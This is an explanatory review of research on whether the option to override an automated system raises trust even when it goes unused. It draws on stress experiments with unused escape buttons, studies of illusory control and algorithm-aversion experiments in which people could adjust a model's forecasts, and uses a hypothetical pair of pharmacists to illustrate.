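# Perceived and actual control over AI: does the option to override a system raise trust when it is rarely used?

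## What is claimed when people say that an override option raises trust?

Many automated systems have an override option, which lets a person stop, correct, reverse or replace what the system does. A driver can brake while the car steers itself, a sales planner can change a program's forecast, and an office worker can halt an AI agent that is carrying out a multi-step task in software on their behalf. Automation researchers commonly hold that people trust a system more when they have such an option. Some go further and hold that the option raises trust even when nobody uses it, as Oetermann, Dautzenberg and colleagues (2022), in *EMMI*, wrote of automated vehicles.

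Suppose two pharmacists, Ruth and Daniel, run shops of the same size and use the same program to order medicines every night. It makes the same choices, good and bad, in both shops. Only Ruth has a stop button, which cancels the order before it goes to the wholesaler, and in three months she never presses it. If both are then asked how far they trust the program and Ruth gives the higher answer, the button may well have made a difference, although it has not changed any orders. It is harder to tell what kind of difference it made. Ruth may feel more in charge, or safer, or she may think better of the program. She may also have understood "the program" to include the button, in which case she and Daniel were rating different things.

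### Control, trust, reliance and safety

Perceived control is a person's belief that they can change what a system does or what happens to them. Thompson and Schlehofer's guide for health researchers, *Perceived Control*, divides it into the belief that effective responses exist and the belief that one has the skill to carry them out. To feel in control, Ruth has to believe that the button cancels an order and that she would recognise a bad order before it leaves.

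Actual control is the chance that Ruth's intervention changes the outcome as she intended. Psychologists have long distinguished it from perceived control. Skinner (1996), in *A Guide to Constructs of Control*, sorted more than 100 terms from this literature and separated objective control, subjective control and experiences of control. Ruth has no experience of stopping the program, so the button can affect her only through what she believes about it.

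People can believe they are able to override a system when they can't, or be able to override it without knowing. Ruth's button may have a fault that nobody has discovered. Daniel may not know that he can cancel an order by phoning the wholesaler before six in the morning. Even a working control doesn't help someone who sees no reason to use it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation malfunctioned. The crew, who might well have believed they were in control, did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

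In the same review, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. The agent can be another person or a machine that acts on the person's behalf. This definition is the usual starting point for discussing trust in automation, and Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, still count it among the most cited.

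Reliance is behaviour, meaning how far people use the system or follow its output. Lee and See borrow a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs about the system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude, and many things can intervene between it and reliance. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance. Daniel may let the program order everything because he is short of staff, even though he does not think much of it.

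Perceived safety is how protected from harm a person feels, which can differ from measured risk. It is the easiest of these to mistake for trust, because people who feel safe and people who trust often behave alike and use the same words. But Ruth can feel safer with a stop button on the screen and still have the same opinion of the program as Daniel.

### Why an override might replace trust

Lee and See describe a different definition of trust as the most widely accepted one. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to the actions of another, in the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the first, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". This definition is a problem for the claim that an override raises trust, because an override that removes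 the vulnerability also reduces the need for trust.

Mayer and colleagues give the example of an employee who works smoothly with a colleague he does not trust. A powerful manager would punish the colleague for any betrayal, so the employee risks little and behaves just as a trusting person would. They call this cooperation without trust. Ruth may be in the same position, because the button limits her risk as the manager limits the employee's.

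In the model, a person compares their level of trust with the level of risk they perceive in the situation, and takes the risk when the trust is greater. Perceived risk covers only what lies outside the relationship with the trusted party, and Mayer and colleagues mention organizational control systems among the things that influence it. A stop button seems to belong among these systems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ruth and Daniel were free to refuse the program and that both trusted it at 5 on a scale of ten. Daniel could not stop the program's order, so he would see a risk of 6 and go on ordering by hand. Ruth has her button, so she would see a risk of 4 in the same order and let the program run, although she would trust it no more than Daniel does.

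Mayer and colleagues add that strong controls can keep trust from growing, because people attribute good behaviour to the controls and so learn nothing about the other party's character. That worry applies better to employees than to an ordering program that makes the same choices with or without an override button. The model is about people. The trustor must see the other party as acting with a will of its own, so a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it.

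People can trust a colleague but only rely on the weather, and software falls somewhere between the two. Some philosophers hold that people can rely on a machine but never, strictly speaking, trust one. Everett and colleagues answer that even if this is right, it leaves open how people in fact treat machines. They cite a preprint in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" and unnatural to say "I trust the moon". That is enough for now to treat trust in AI as something people can feel and report.

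*Trust and control* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2000) offers a way to reconcile the two by separating strict trust, which concerns the other party's own willingness and competence, from the global trust that a person needs before relying on that party. Control opposes strict trust but completes global trust, because a safeguard can make up for what someone's faith in the other party lacks. The person must then also trust the safeguard or whoever operates it. So if Ruth's button has raised her trust at all, it may have raised her global trust, which includes trust in the button.

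Castelfranchi and Falcone accept that control can increase strict trust by making the other party more willing or more effective. But they distinguish controls that push the other party to behave well from controls that limit the damage after a mistake. A stop button mostly limits damage, and if the program behaves identically in both shops, the button has not made it more effective.

### The program, and the program with its button

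This gives Ruth two different things to trust, and ordinary survey questions rarely separate them. Lee and See point out that a person may trust a whole system or one function of it. When asked about "the system", Ruth, unlike Daniel, can reasonably count the button as part of it.

Suppose the program sends a bad order on one night in a hundred, and Ruth would notice and cancel half of the bad orders in time. Daniel's shop then receives the wrong stock on one night in a hundred, and Ruth's on one night in two hundred. If p is the program's error rate and c is the chance that the person catches an error, errors get through at a rate of p(1 − c). (This leaves out the nights on which she would cancel a good order by mistake.) Trust in the program alone should depend on p, which is the same for both pharmacists. Trust in the program together with its button should depend on p(1 − c), so Ruth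 has good reason to report more trust than Daniel, provided that c is as large as she thinks. Her actual control determines the true value of c, and her perceived control is her estimate of it.

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do, overtrust when it exceeds that, and distrust when it falls short. The program is equally capable in both shops, so calibrated trust in the program itself would be the same in both. If the button alone has changed Ruth's opinion of the program, at least one of the two pharmacists is misjudging it. That could be Daniel, who may distrust a good program, and the button may have brought Ruth closer to the truth by accident.

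The button can reasonably improve Ruth's opinion of the program in one way, as evidence about the program. Lee and See name three bases of trust in automation: its performance, the process it uses, and the purpose its designers had in making it. Ruth might infer from the button that the designers wanted pharmacists to stay in charge, and think better of their purpose. She might equally infer that they expect mistakes, and think worse of the program's performance. The definitions don't determine which inference people will draw.

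### Three claims under one sentence

Someone who says that an override option raises trust may mean only that people are more willing to use a system when they have the option. This claim is about intention and reliance, and it is tested most directly by experiments in which people may modify an algorithm's forecasts. Greater willingness may be all that matters to a company that sells ordering programs, but it does not show that trust has risen, since a lower perceived risk would have the same effect.

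A stronger claim is that people with the option think better of the system itself. If so, Ruth would give a higher figure than Daniel when asked how often the program gets an order right. Greater use would not establish this claim, and people who think better of the system may still not use it more. Everett and colleagues report that much research has found people who say they trust an AI system but do not use it. They also cite a cross-cultural preprint in which participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet changed their judgements to a similar degree after advice from either.

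A further claim is that one or both of these effects appear even when people never use the option. A person who overrides a system changes the results, perhaps for the better, and learns that the control works. Either could raise trust even if merely having the option did not. If an effect appears without use, neither can explain it, so it must come from some belief about the option.

But the fact that Ruth never used the button is weak evidence that the system didn't need overriding. She may have left it alone because every order was good, because she missed the bad ones, because she doubted that the button worked, or because she never looked at the orders. With an error rate of one night in a hundred, the chance of ninety good nights in a row is 0.99 to the power of 90, or about 40 per cent, so it is more likely than not that at least one bad order went out while she could have stopped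 it.

### What a clean test needs

The experimenter has to assign the option at random. If Ruth had chosen the version with the button, she might differ from Daniel in other ways that affect trust. People vary in how much they want control, and Thompson and Schlehofer list questionnaires that measure this desire separately from perceived control. People also vary in their general propensity to trust, which, according to Mayer and colleagues, shapes their trust in another party before they know anything about it. Random assignment balances such traits across the groups, at least when the groups are large. The experimenter should also ask participants about perceived control, because an option they don't notice or don't believe works cannot have given them a sense of control.

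The system has to behave identically for everyone, which is difficult because an override often brings other changes. A program that waits for a possible stop runs more slowly, and one that displays each order beforehand shows its user more about how it works. Daniel would need the same delay and the same display, without the button. Both users also have to see the same mistakes. As Everett and colleagues note, people quickly lose trust in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, especially on a task they consider easy. One conspicuous error in one shop could therefore outweigh any effect of the button.

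Studies need to record how often people used the override, and preferably how often they had reason to. Comparing only the people who never used it with everyone who had no override undoes the random assignment, because those who never used it may have trusted the system from the start. An experimenter could then mistake their existing trust for an effect of the override. It is safer to measure trust before anyone has had occasion to use the override, or to run a system so reliable that hardly anyone does, though the second approach teaches little about systems that fail.

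A study also needs to measure trust separately from satisfaction and willingness to use the program, since Ruth may simply like having the button. Existing questionnaires do not make this easy. Everett and colleagues observe that many of them mix questions about whether people trust a system with questions about whether it is reliable, and that behavioural studies count reliance, delegation or a change of judgement as trust. A study of override options could ask how many of the program's next hundred orders will be right and, separately, on how many nights the shop will receive the wrong stock. Satisfaction, perceived safety and the wish to keep using the program would each need their own question.

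It would also help to ask Ruth what she would do if the button disappeared tonight. Her answer would come close to measuring trust as Mayer and colleagues define it, because it would show how exposed she is willing to be without a means of control. If she would let the program run more readily than Daniel does, the button has probably improved her opinion of the program. If she would go back to ordering by hand, she may have trusted the program only in combination with the button, although she might also give that answer because she was annoyed at losing the button.

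## Can an escape that people do not use calm them, and why?

The idea that an unused option can change how people feel comes from experiments on stress, and it is older than most of the systems to which researchers now apply it. Psychologists exposed volunteers to loud noise, electric shocks or air that made them breathless, and some of the volunteers could stop the exposure or believed they could. These experiments did not test trust in machines, but their results bear on the oddest part of the claim about overrides, that an option can help people who do not use it.

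### The noise button

Glass, Singer and Friedman reported the best-known of these experiments in *Psychic Cost of Adaptation to an Environmental Stressor* (1969), and Glass and Singer extended the work in their book *Urban Stress* (1972). Volunteers worked through bursts of loud noise. Some had a button that would stop the noise, but the experimenters asked them not to press it unless they felt they had to. Singer and Glass write in *Making Your World More Livable*, an account for general readers, that most of the people with a button never pressed it, and so heard the same noise as those without one.

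After the noise ended, people who had worked without a button made errors in reading and arithmetic, tolerated little frustration and were unwilling to do favours for others. People who had worked with one showed almost none of these after-effects. Singer and Glass think such after-effects come from adapting to noise. In their view, people brace themselves and work about as well in a noisy office as in a quiet one, but the strain affects them later.

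After-effects are useful as a measure because people often don't notice them. According to Singer and Glass, people complain about loud, regular noise that leaves no after-effects, but not about mild, irregular noise that does. So the volunteers with a button were probably not just giving the experimenters the answers they hoped for. For the same reason, the button may have protected them from after-effects without making them feel any calmer.

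A disconnected button would presumably have had the same effect on people who never pressed it, so the experiment was about perceived control. In *Aftereffects Associated with One or Two Stressors*, Collins, Baum and Singer looked for the same pattern when people had actual control and used it repeatedly. Volunteers solved arithmetic problems aloud for 21 minutes while a 95-decibel noise, a flashing strobe light or both came on 18 times at random intervals. Some knew a key sequence that ended the disturbance.

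Afterwards, volunteers with complete control found about 60 per cent of the errors in a proofreading task, against 49 per cent for those without control. They also kept at a letter-guessing task for 165 seconds on average, against 85, and their adrenaline, measured from urine samples, had risen less. But the researchers had told the volunteers without control that some sequence of keys would work when none did, so they spent the session trying keys in vain. Part of the gap may come from that frustration.

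Some of the volunteers who faced both disturbances could stop the noise but not the light. They proofread a little better than those who could stop neither (they caught 47 per cent of errors against 42) and persisted much longer (120 seconds against 67). Complete control had better averages, at 54 per cent and 153 seconds, but Collins and colleagues found no significant difference between it and partial control. Even partial control seems to help, at least when people can see it working.

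Klein, Faraday and Quigley (2004) studied the after-effects of stress on behaviour and the body in *Gender Differences in Biobehavioral Aftereffects of Stress on Eating*, and concluded that perceived control was especially important for women. The evidence from outside the laboratory is thinner. In *Human response to environmental noise*, a survey of 1,015 people about aircraft noise, those who felt more in control reported being less affected in some ways but not in others. Perceived control predicted the effects it was linked to better than the noise level did. We can't tell from a survey whether feeling in control protected these people or whether those who suffered most had concluded that they could do nothing.

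### Controls that did nothing

In *Reduction of Stress in Humans Through Nonveridical Perceived Control of Aversive Stimulation*, Geer, Davison and Gatchel (1970) led some people to believe falsely that they had control over electric shocks. Forty volunteers had to react as soon as they felt a six-second shock. After ten trials, the experimenters told half of them that they could shorten the shocks by reacting faster, and told the other half only that the shocks would be shorter. Everyone then received three-second shocks, however quickly they reacted.

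The volunteers who believed they were shortening the shocks had fewer spontaneous changes in skin conductance, a measure of arousal that depends on sweating, and they responded less strongly when a shock began. Both groups had made the same kind of response and received the same shocks, so the belief seems to explain the difference. The drop from six seconds to three would have looked to these volunteers like proof that they were succeeding. The psychologist Ellen Langer later popularized the term "the illusion of control" for such beliefs. But the volunteers thought they were exercising control on every trial, so the experiment does not show whether an unused option would have the same effect.

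Breathing air with extra carbon dioxide makes people breathless and often brings on panic attacks in patients with panic disorder. Sanderson, Rapee and Barlow (1989), in *The Influence of an Illusion of Control on Panic Attacks*, had such patients breathe air with 5.5 per cent carbon dioxide. All the patients were told that while a light was on, they could turn a dial to reduce the carbon dioxide if they wished. The light came on for only half of them, and the dial had no effect for anyone.

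Patients who believed they had no control were significantly more likely to report a panic attack. They also reported more symptoms, more intense symptoms, greater anxiety and more catastrophic thoughts. More of them felt that the experience resembled the panic attacks they had in daily life. All the patients breathed the full mixture, so the gas cannot explain the difference. The result is evidence about an unused option only to the extent that patients left the dial alone, because a patient who turned it and felt better had used the option, even though the dial did nothing.

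A later experiment did not find the effect. In *Instructional Set and Physiological Response to CO2 Inhalation*, 37 patients with panic disorder and 16 other people breathed 5 per cent carbon dioxide for 20 minutes and, after a rest, 7 per cent for another 20. Each person first watched one of three videotapes, which gave basic instructions, reassured them that the procedure was safe, or showed them how to lower the concentration with a working dial. Raters judged who had panicked without knowing which tape each person had seen. Patients panicked at about the same rate whichever tape they had watched. Reassurance made people feel less breathless at 5 per cent but not at 7, and the dial made no significant difference to anything the researchers measured.

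The researchers question whether an illusion of control can counter the effects of the gas, and they credit their result to the blind raters, the standard videotapes and the working dial. These were improvements, and the working dial should even have given the patients who had it an advantage, since anyone who turned it breathed less of the gas. But the study was small for three groups. The researchers calculated that it had a 53 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size they expected, so they would have missed such an effect almost half the time. They also checked whether patients felt reassured and thought about safety, but not whether those with the dial felt in control. Together, the two studies leave the effect of the dial in doubt.

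### An antidote that nobody took

The clearest case of an unused option is a supposed caffeine antidote that no one took. In *Effects of Anxiety Sensitivity and Perceived Control on Emotional Responding*, Telch, Silverman and Schmidt (1996) gave 72 students 450 milligrams of caffeine, about as much as in four cups of coffee. They left the antidote with half of the students and asked them to try their hardest not to take it, but said they could if the discomfort became too great. They told the other students that they could leave the study, but that the effects would probably last several hours either way.

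The researchers had chosen students who scored either high or low on anxiety sensitivity, the fear of bodily sensations such as a racing heart. Among the highly sensitive students, those with the antidote beside them averaged 3.6 for panic-like symptoms after 75 minutes, and those without it averaged 9.1. Their negative mood scores were 13.9 and 17.6, respectively. Among the students with low sensitivity, the antidote made almost no difference, with symptom scores of 1.6 and 1.7. Only three students had panic attacks, two of them with the antidote, which is too few to compare the groups.

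The data suggest, but do not establish, that an unused escape helps only anxious people. The direct test of this, the interaction between sensitivity and control, was not significant for symptoms (p = 0.08) or mood (p = 0.12). The students with low sensitivity also had so few symptoms that an antidote could hardly have reduced them.

Telch and colleagues also warned the half of the students who had no antidote that they faced hours of unavoidable effects. Among the highly sensitive students, average symptoms rose from 5.6 to 9.1 after the caffeine in those who had heard the warning, and fell slightly, from 4.2 to 3.6, in those with the antidote. This difference may have arisen because the antidote calmed one group or because the warning alarmed the other. A group that received the caffeine with neither message would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

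### A limit on the worst

In *Controllability and Human Stress*, Miller (1979) reviewed the experiments up to that time and proposed the minimax hypothesis, a possible explanation for why an option can calm people who don't use it. According to this hypothesis, people who control an unpleasant event attribute their relief to a stable cause, their own response, which will still be available next time. They can therefore count on future danger staying below some maximum. People without control may get the same relief, but they have no guarantee that it will come again.

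Suppose two volunteers both fear that a noise could reach 9 on a ten-point scale of unpleasantness (the numbers are invented). One has a button that stops the noise and would press it at 7, so she can expect nothing worse than about 7. If the noise never goes above 5, she never presses the button and both volunteers hear the same thing, but the one without a button spends the whole session fearing that it will reach 9.

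On this account, an unused option should help most while people wait, especially when they fear something worse than what they get. It should not help people who doubt that the button works or that they could press it in time. The antidote experiment fits this account fairly well, since the students who benefited were those most afraid of the caffeine's possible effects.

Another possible explanation is predictability. A person who can end a noise also knows when it will end, and unpleasant events do less harm when people can predict them. Singer and Glass mention that people who live beside a railway with a regular timetable soon stop noticing the trains. Sherrod, Hage and colleagues (1977) gave volunteers control over the start of a noise, its end, or both. Starting the noise themselves let people know when it was coming, while ending it let them limit it. The more control volunteers had,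 the fewer errors they made during the noise and the more they persisted afterwards. Both kinds of control may therefore contribute, so it is hard to attribute the whole effect to people's ability to limit how bad the noise gets.

An unused button, however, does not help people predict when the next burst will come or how long it will last. If control helped only by making events predictable, the button should have had no effect on the people who left it alone. Carr (1985), in *The effects of actual and potential stressor control*, tested this more strictly. In one experiment, people had actual control over bursts of loud noise, and in another they had control they did not use. In both, a comparison group without control heard the same pattern of noise and had the same information about it. Carr also matched the groups for age, sex, neuroticism, extraversion, desire for control and coping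 style.

In both experiments, the people with control showed less physiological stress while they waited for the noise. This is good evidence that an unused option does something beyond making events predictable. But Carr found no reliable difference in the body's response to the noise itself, or in how much stress people reported at any point, so the effect was much narrower than "calm" suggests. It also fits poorly with the antidote experiment, where the differences did appear in this kind of self-report.

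Miller also thought that controllable events might hurt less, assuming that pain is milder for someone who is already relaxed. Carr's volunteers were less aroused before the noise but responded to it about as strongly as the others. His results support the part of the minimax account about waiting, but not Miller's added assumption about pain.

The safety-signal account also concerns waiting, and holds that people relax when they have a reliable signal that no harm is coming for the moment. When people switch off a noise, the quiet that follows is such a signal. People who never press the button don't get that signal, so the account predicts that the option won't benefit them. Its defenders could reply that the button itself signals safety, but that stretches the idea a long way, because the button doesn't mark any period as free of noise, and the noise still comes. Miller judged the evidence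 "rather inconsistent" with this account. She was harsher on relevant-feedback theory. That theory attributes the benefit of control to the feedback people get when their responses succeed, and people who make no response get no such feedback.

### Helplessness, choice and success

None of this fully explains the after-effects, which appear when the noise is over and there is nothing left to dread. Collins and colleagues turn to the theory of learned helplessness, which the psychologist Martin Seligman and his co-workers developed. It holds that people who find that nothing they do makes a difference learn to stop trying, and carry that lesson over to the next task. This fits the volunteers who pressed keys in vain and then gave up early on a puzzle. The theory predicts a milder benefit from an unused button, because people who have one never learn that it works but never learn that they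 are helpless either. It is compatible with the minimax account. Helplessness may explain why people give up afterwards, and minimax may explain how they react while waiting for the noise.

Perhaps people simply value having a choice. Leotti, Iyengar and Ochsner (2010), in *Born to Choose*, argued that the need for control is biological and that choosing is rewarding in itself. They cited evidence that people and animals prefer to have a choice even when it does not improve the outcome, and that brain regions involved in reward respond to having one. On this view, a volunteer with a button has a choice throughout the session, so whether they use it matters little.

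If choice is valuable in itself, an option should help even when people have nothing to fear. On the minimax account, an option helps by limiting the worst outcome, so it should do little for someone who expects nothing bad. The students with low anxiety sensitivity, who did not benefit from the antidote, mildly support the minimax account. A Swedish study of commuters supports the choice account. Singer and Glass report that passengers who boarded a train to Stockholm at its first stop and travelled for an hour and forty minutes experienced considerably less stress than those who boarded midway and travelled for fifty minutes. They attribute this to the freedom to choose a seat, arrange parcels and sit with friends, none of which limits a serious harm. But the passengers used these choices, so the study does not show whether an unused option calms people. People who live at the end of a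 line may also differ from those who live halfway along it.

Self-justification could also explain the noise button's effect. People who chose to sit through noise they could have stopped may justify that choice by deciding that the noise was not so bad. Asking them not to press the button would strengthen the effect, because holding out would then be a small achievement. In that case, the benefit would come from the volunteers' restraint, not from having an escape available. An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by giving some people a button without asking them to avoid it, and keeping the noise mild enough that few would want to press it.

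Newer studies are larger, but they mostly concern control that people exercise. Fielder and colleagues (2025), in *Sense of control buffers against stress*, had online participants try to stop a spinning wheel, with 473 people in one study and 295 in another. Those who felt more in control reported less stress, even after the researchers allowed for how difficult people found the task. According to eLife's published assessment, the design did not separate control from the rate of reward. Because participants used their control, those with more of it also won more, and winning may have reduced their stress.

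Success can also be mistaken for control. In *Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade*, Studer, Geniole and colleagues (2020) made people feel more in control simply by raising the share of good outcomes they received. The old noise button was a better test in this respect, because a button that nobody presses cannot bring anyone success. Any benefit must come from having it or from deciding not to press it.

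### When control does not help

Averill (1973) reviewed the early research in *Personal Control over Aversive Stimuli and Its Relationship to Stress* and distinguished behavioural control (acting on the event), cognitive control (how a person interprets the event) and decisional control (choosing among courses of action). He found that each could increase stress as well as reduce it, depending on what it meant to the person. The noise button offered both behavioural and decisional control, which is one reason it is hard to tell which of them helped.

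*Will It Hurt Less If I Can Control It?* (Thompson, 1981) found that believing one has an effective response tends to reduce anxiety beforehand and helps people endure the event, but does not reliably make the event less painful. Carr's later noise experiments had much the same results. Thompson, too, held that the benefit depended on what the control meant to the person. A patient who can halt a dental procedure may feel protected, or may take the option as a hint that the procedure is likely to go wrong.

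In *Negative Reactions to Increases in Perceived Personal Control*, Burger (1989) reviewed studies in which more control made people feel or perform worse, and proposed three conditions under which this happens. People may worry about looking bad to others if they use the control poorly. They may think a good outcome is less likely when it depends on them. Or the control may make an unpleasant event more predictable in a way that keeps their attention on it.

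Burger's conditions matter for unused options because having an option can bring responsibility. The volunteers in the noise experiment risked very little by not pressing the button, because they would know at once if the noise became unbearable and nobody would blame them for having waited. But if a bad order reaches the shop of Ruth, the pharmacist with the stop button in the earlier example, her employer may ask why she did not stop it. Daniel has no button and will not face that question, so Ruth might well feel worse for having one.

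### Distress and trust

All these experiments measured distress, arousal, panic or persistence. The experimenters did not ask the volunteers how much they trusted the equipment. In the noise studies, that question would hardly have made sense, because a noise has no competence to judge. Having a button might make a volunteer mind the noise less, but it would not make her think better of it.

The minimax account, which has the best support for the waiting period, does not predict that the button would raise Ruth's trust. Limiting how bad the outcome can get lowers perceived risk, and in Mayer and colleagues' model that can change what people do without changing their trust. If the button affects Ruth as the noise button affected the volunteers, the effect should appear first in how safe she feels.

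Two practical differences weaken the comparison further. People feel the harm from noise and breathlessness, so they know when to use the control, but Ruth gets no such warning of a bad order. The volunteers were also under real strain, and the antidote had no measurable effect on the students whom the caffeine hardly troubled. A pharmacist who has never worried much about her ordering program has little distress for a button to relieve.

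## Do people accept an imperfect algorithm more readily if they may change its answers?

Unlike the noise in the stress experiments, a forecasting model can be right or wrong, so people can judge it, and researchers can count how many agree to use it. Statistical models usually forecast better than people do, yet many professionals ignore them or give them too little weight. Researchers became interested in control partly as a way to change this.

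In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and two colleagues called one form of this reluctance algorithm aversion. As *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) describes their task, participants played a business school's admissions officer and predicted how each applicant would rank among their peers. Most people who knew nothing about a statistical model's record were willing to rely on it. People who had seen it make mistakes were much more likely to choose a human's forecasts, even when they had also seen the model do better.

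In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the same researchers (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reasoned that people might tolerate a model's mistakes if they could step in whenever they suspected one. Most later experiments on the question build on this work.

### A model that people could change

In the first study, 288 people in a university laboratory estimated how 20 real high-school students had ranked in a standardized mathematics test. They worked from nine facts about each student and answered in percentiles (a student at the 70th percentile did better than about 70 per cent of test-takers). They could also use a statistical model, which the researchers truthfully described as off by 17.5 percentiles on average. People earned a $5 bonus if their estimates were within five percentiles on average, and $1 less for every further five percentiles of error, with nothing for errors above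 25.

Before they began, most participants had to commit to using either the model or their own judgement. When they could not change the model's forecasts, 32 per cent chose it, compared with 76 per cent when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles and 73 per cent when they could overrule ten of the 20 forecasts. Participants who could not change the model's forecasts made larger errors and earned less because more of them had turned the model down, not because they were worse at forecasting.

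One group did not have to choose; its members saw all of the model's forecasts and could use them however they liked. On average they moved the forecasts by about eight percentiles, and none had an average error above 28. Dietvorst and colleagues think that seeing the model's forecast first kept people from straying far from it.

The second study tested how much freedom to adjust a model's forecasts people need before they will choose to use it. On Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, 816 participants faced the same forecasting problem for smaller bonuses. Of those who could not change the forecasts, 47 per cent chose the model, compared with 71 per cent of those who could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles, 71 per cent with a limit of five, and 68 per cent with a limit of two. Cutting the limit from ten percentiles to two made no detectable difference,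 though the researchers could not rule out a small effect.

A limit of two percentiles gives people very little actual control. Someone who moved every forecast by the full two percentiles in the right direction would reduce an average error of 17.5 percentiles to 15.5. In this study the bonus started at 50 cents and fell by ten cents for every five percentiles of error, so both results would have earned 20 cents. The option could have raised the bonus for a participant whose average error happened to fall near the edge of a pay band, but probably few people chose the model for that reason.

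### What people wanted from the option

The idea that people value choice for its own sake fits this result better than Miller's minimax hypothesis, which explains the stress experiments fairly well but not this finding. The minimax hypothesis holds that an option calms people by limiting how bad things can get, but an adjustment of two percentiles barely reduces the error in a forecast that may be off by 40. Dietvorst and colleagues similarly conclude that their participants wanted some control over the forecasts but were not very concerned with how much they had.

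Participants may also have overestimated how much a small correction could help. They chose before making any forecasts, and few can have worked out how a correction would affect their bonus. If they did overestimate it, their perceived control exceeded their actual control, and they chose the model for a practical but mistaken reason. The researchers could have tested this by asking people beforehand how much they expected their adjustments to improve the forecasts.

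A supplementary experiment with about 2,000 participants suggests that people more readily rely on an imperfect forecaster, whether a person or an algorithm, if they can adjust the forecasts. Some participants could use a model's forecasts and others could use those of an earlier participant who was not an expert. The researchers told everyone that their source was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Being able to adjust the forecasts by up to five percentiles raised the share who chose the model's from 46 to 69 per cent. It raised the share who chose the other person's by a similar amount, from 21 to 41 per cent.

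This finding casts doubt on the claim that an override builds trust in machines. If the option to change forecasts worked by reducing a specific distrust of algorithms, it should have had a smaller effect on acceptance of human advice than of algorithmic advice. It seems more likely that people accept forecasts they may alter because they give up less control by doing so, whether a person or an algorithm made the forecasts.

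### Did they think better of the model?

At the end of the first two studies, participants estimated the model's average error and rated their confidence in it. Dietvorst and colleagues found no interesting differences between the groups on either measure, although being able to change the forecasts had greatly increased the number who chose the model. Everyone had read that the average error was 17.5 percentiles, which left little room for the estimates to differ but more for the confidence ratings.

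Their third study, with 818 online participants, gives the claim more support. In the first round, half of the participants had to accept the model's forecasts for ten students unchanged. A quarter could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles, and the other quarter could change them freely. Everyone then rated the method and learned how large the errors had been. For a second round, they chose between the model alone, their own judgement alone and a model they could adjust.

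Participants who could adjust the model were clearly more satisfied with their method but only slightly more confident that it had performed well, and the difference in confidence was not statistically significant. Ruth, the pharmacist with the stop button, might likewise enjoy having the button without believing that it improves her orders.

For the second round, 30 per cent of the people who had been able to change the model's forecasts chose to use the model alone, compared with 12 per cent of those who had had to use its forecasts unchanged. Ruth would face a similar choice if her button disappeared. People who had had some control were more willing to give it up, as one would expect if they had come to trust the model itself. At the end of the study, they also had more confidence in the model relative to themselves and rated its accuracy higher relative to their own.

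But the two groups had different information. People held to the model in the first round made no forecasts of their own, so they learned how far off the model was but not how far off they would have been. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made these participants favour their own judgement. People who could adjust the model's forecasts saw that their adjusted forecasts still had large errors, which could have lowered their opinion of themselves without raising their opinion of the model. Those held to the model may also have wanted something to do after only looking at ten forecasts.

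In a fairer comparison, all participants would write down their own forecasts, as they did in the first two studies, and then see both their own errors and the model's. If those who could change the model's forecasts still preferred the model alone, their experience of the task could not explain that preference.

In an undergraduate study, *Trust and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Nguyen (2023) asked 120 adults to imagine systems that drove a car, flew a plane, checked spelling or recommended films, and that gave people low, medium or high control. She measured trust with an established questionnaire. Participants trusted the systems less when control was low, but trust did not differ significantly between medium and high control, which resembles the insensitivity in the forecasting experiments.

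Participants also rated how much control they thought they had, putting low control at 2.13 on a five-point scale, medium at 3.87 and high at 4.16, so the step from medium to high may have been too small for them to notice. The car's role also changed, from making every decision under low control to acting as an assistant under high control. People may reasonably trust an assistant more than a machine that has to do the whole job, even if they don't think about their own power to intervene.

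An experiment in *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) has the same difficulty. In it, 116 people played a cooperative game with an AI partner, and they judged the partner more predictable and more effective when they could control how it behaved. Since they used the controls, the partner may really have been more predictable and useful to them. Ruth's program, by contrast, makes the same choices whether or not she has a button.

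### Uptake and accuracy

People often make a model's forecasts worse when they change them. Dietvorst and colleagues still defend letting people make changes, because people will then use a model they would otherwise reject. In the second round of their third study, people who relied on their own judgement were off by 24.5 percentiles on average, and people who used the model unchanged were off by 18.2. Those who adjusted its forecasts by at most ten percentiles did about as well, at 17.9, but those who changed them freely were off by 20.3.

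These figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose that 47 per cent of people accept a model they cannot change and 71 per cent accept one they can adjust by ten percentiles, as in the second study. With the errors from the third, the average error across everyone would be about 21.5 percentiles without the option and 19.8 with it. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the extra people who use the model. (The calculation is only approximate, because the people who chose each method may have differed in skill.)

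An option to adjust would therefore not be worth offering where people already accept the model, or where the alternative is just as good. Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested such a case in *Putting a human in the loop*. Their 292 participants, many of them students at a technical university in Zurich, faced the same mathematics scores but chose between a model's recommendations and another person's. The researchers told them that both sources were equally accurate, and selected the recommendations so that the two never differed by more than two percentiles.

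Participants who could not change the recommendation they chose picked the model 66 per cent of the time, while those who could change it picked the model about 73 per cent of the time. This gain is much smaller than in the earlier experiments, and the 66 per cent baseline shows no aversion to algorithms. The result is also less secure than the reported p-value of 0.01 suggests, because each person chose four times and the test appears to treat these choices as if they came from different people.

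This result is also hard to reconcile with the supplementary experiment on human advice. In that experiment, the ability to adjust advice made a model and a person more attractive by about the same amount, which should leave the preference between them unchanged. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, it shifted that preference towards the model. Among other differences in design, their participants who could adjust the recommendations had a 40 per cent chance of getting the source they had not chosen. This let the researchers compare how people treat advice they wanted and advice they didn't, but it also made the choice matter less for that group.

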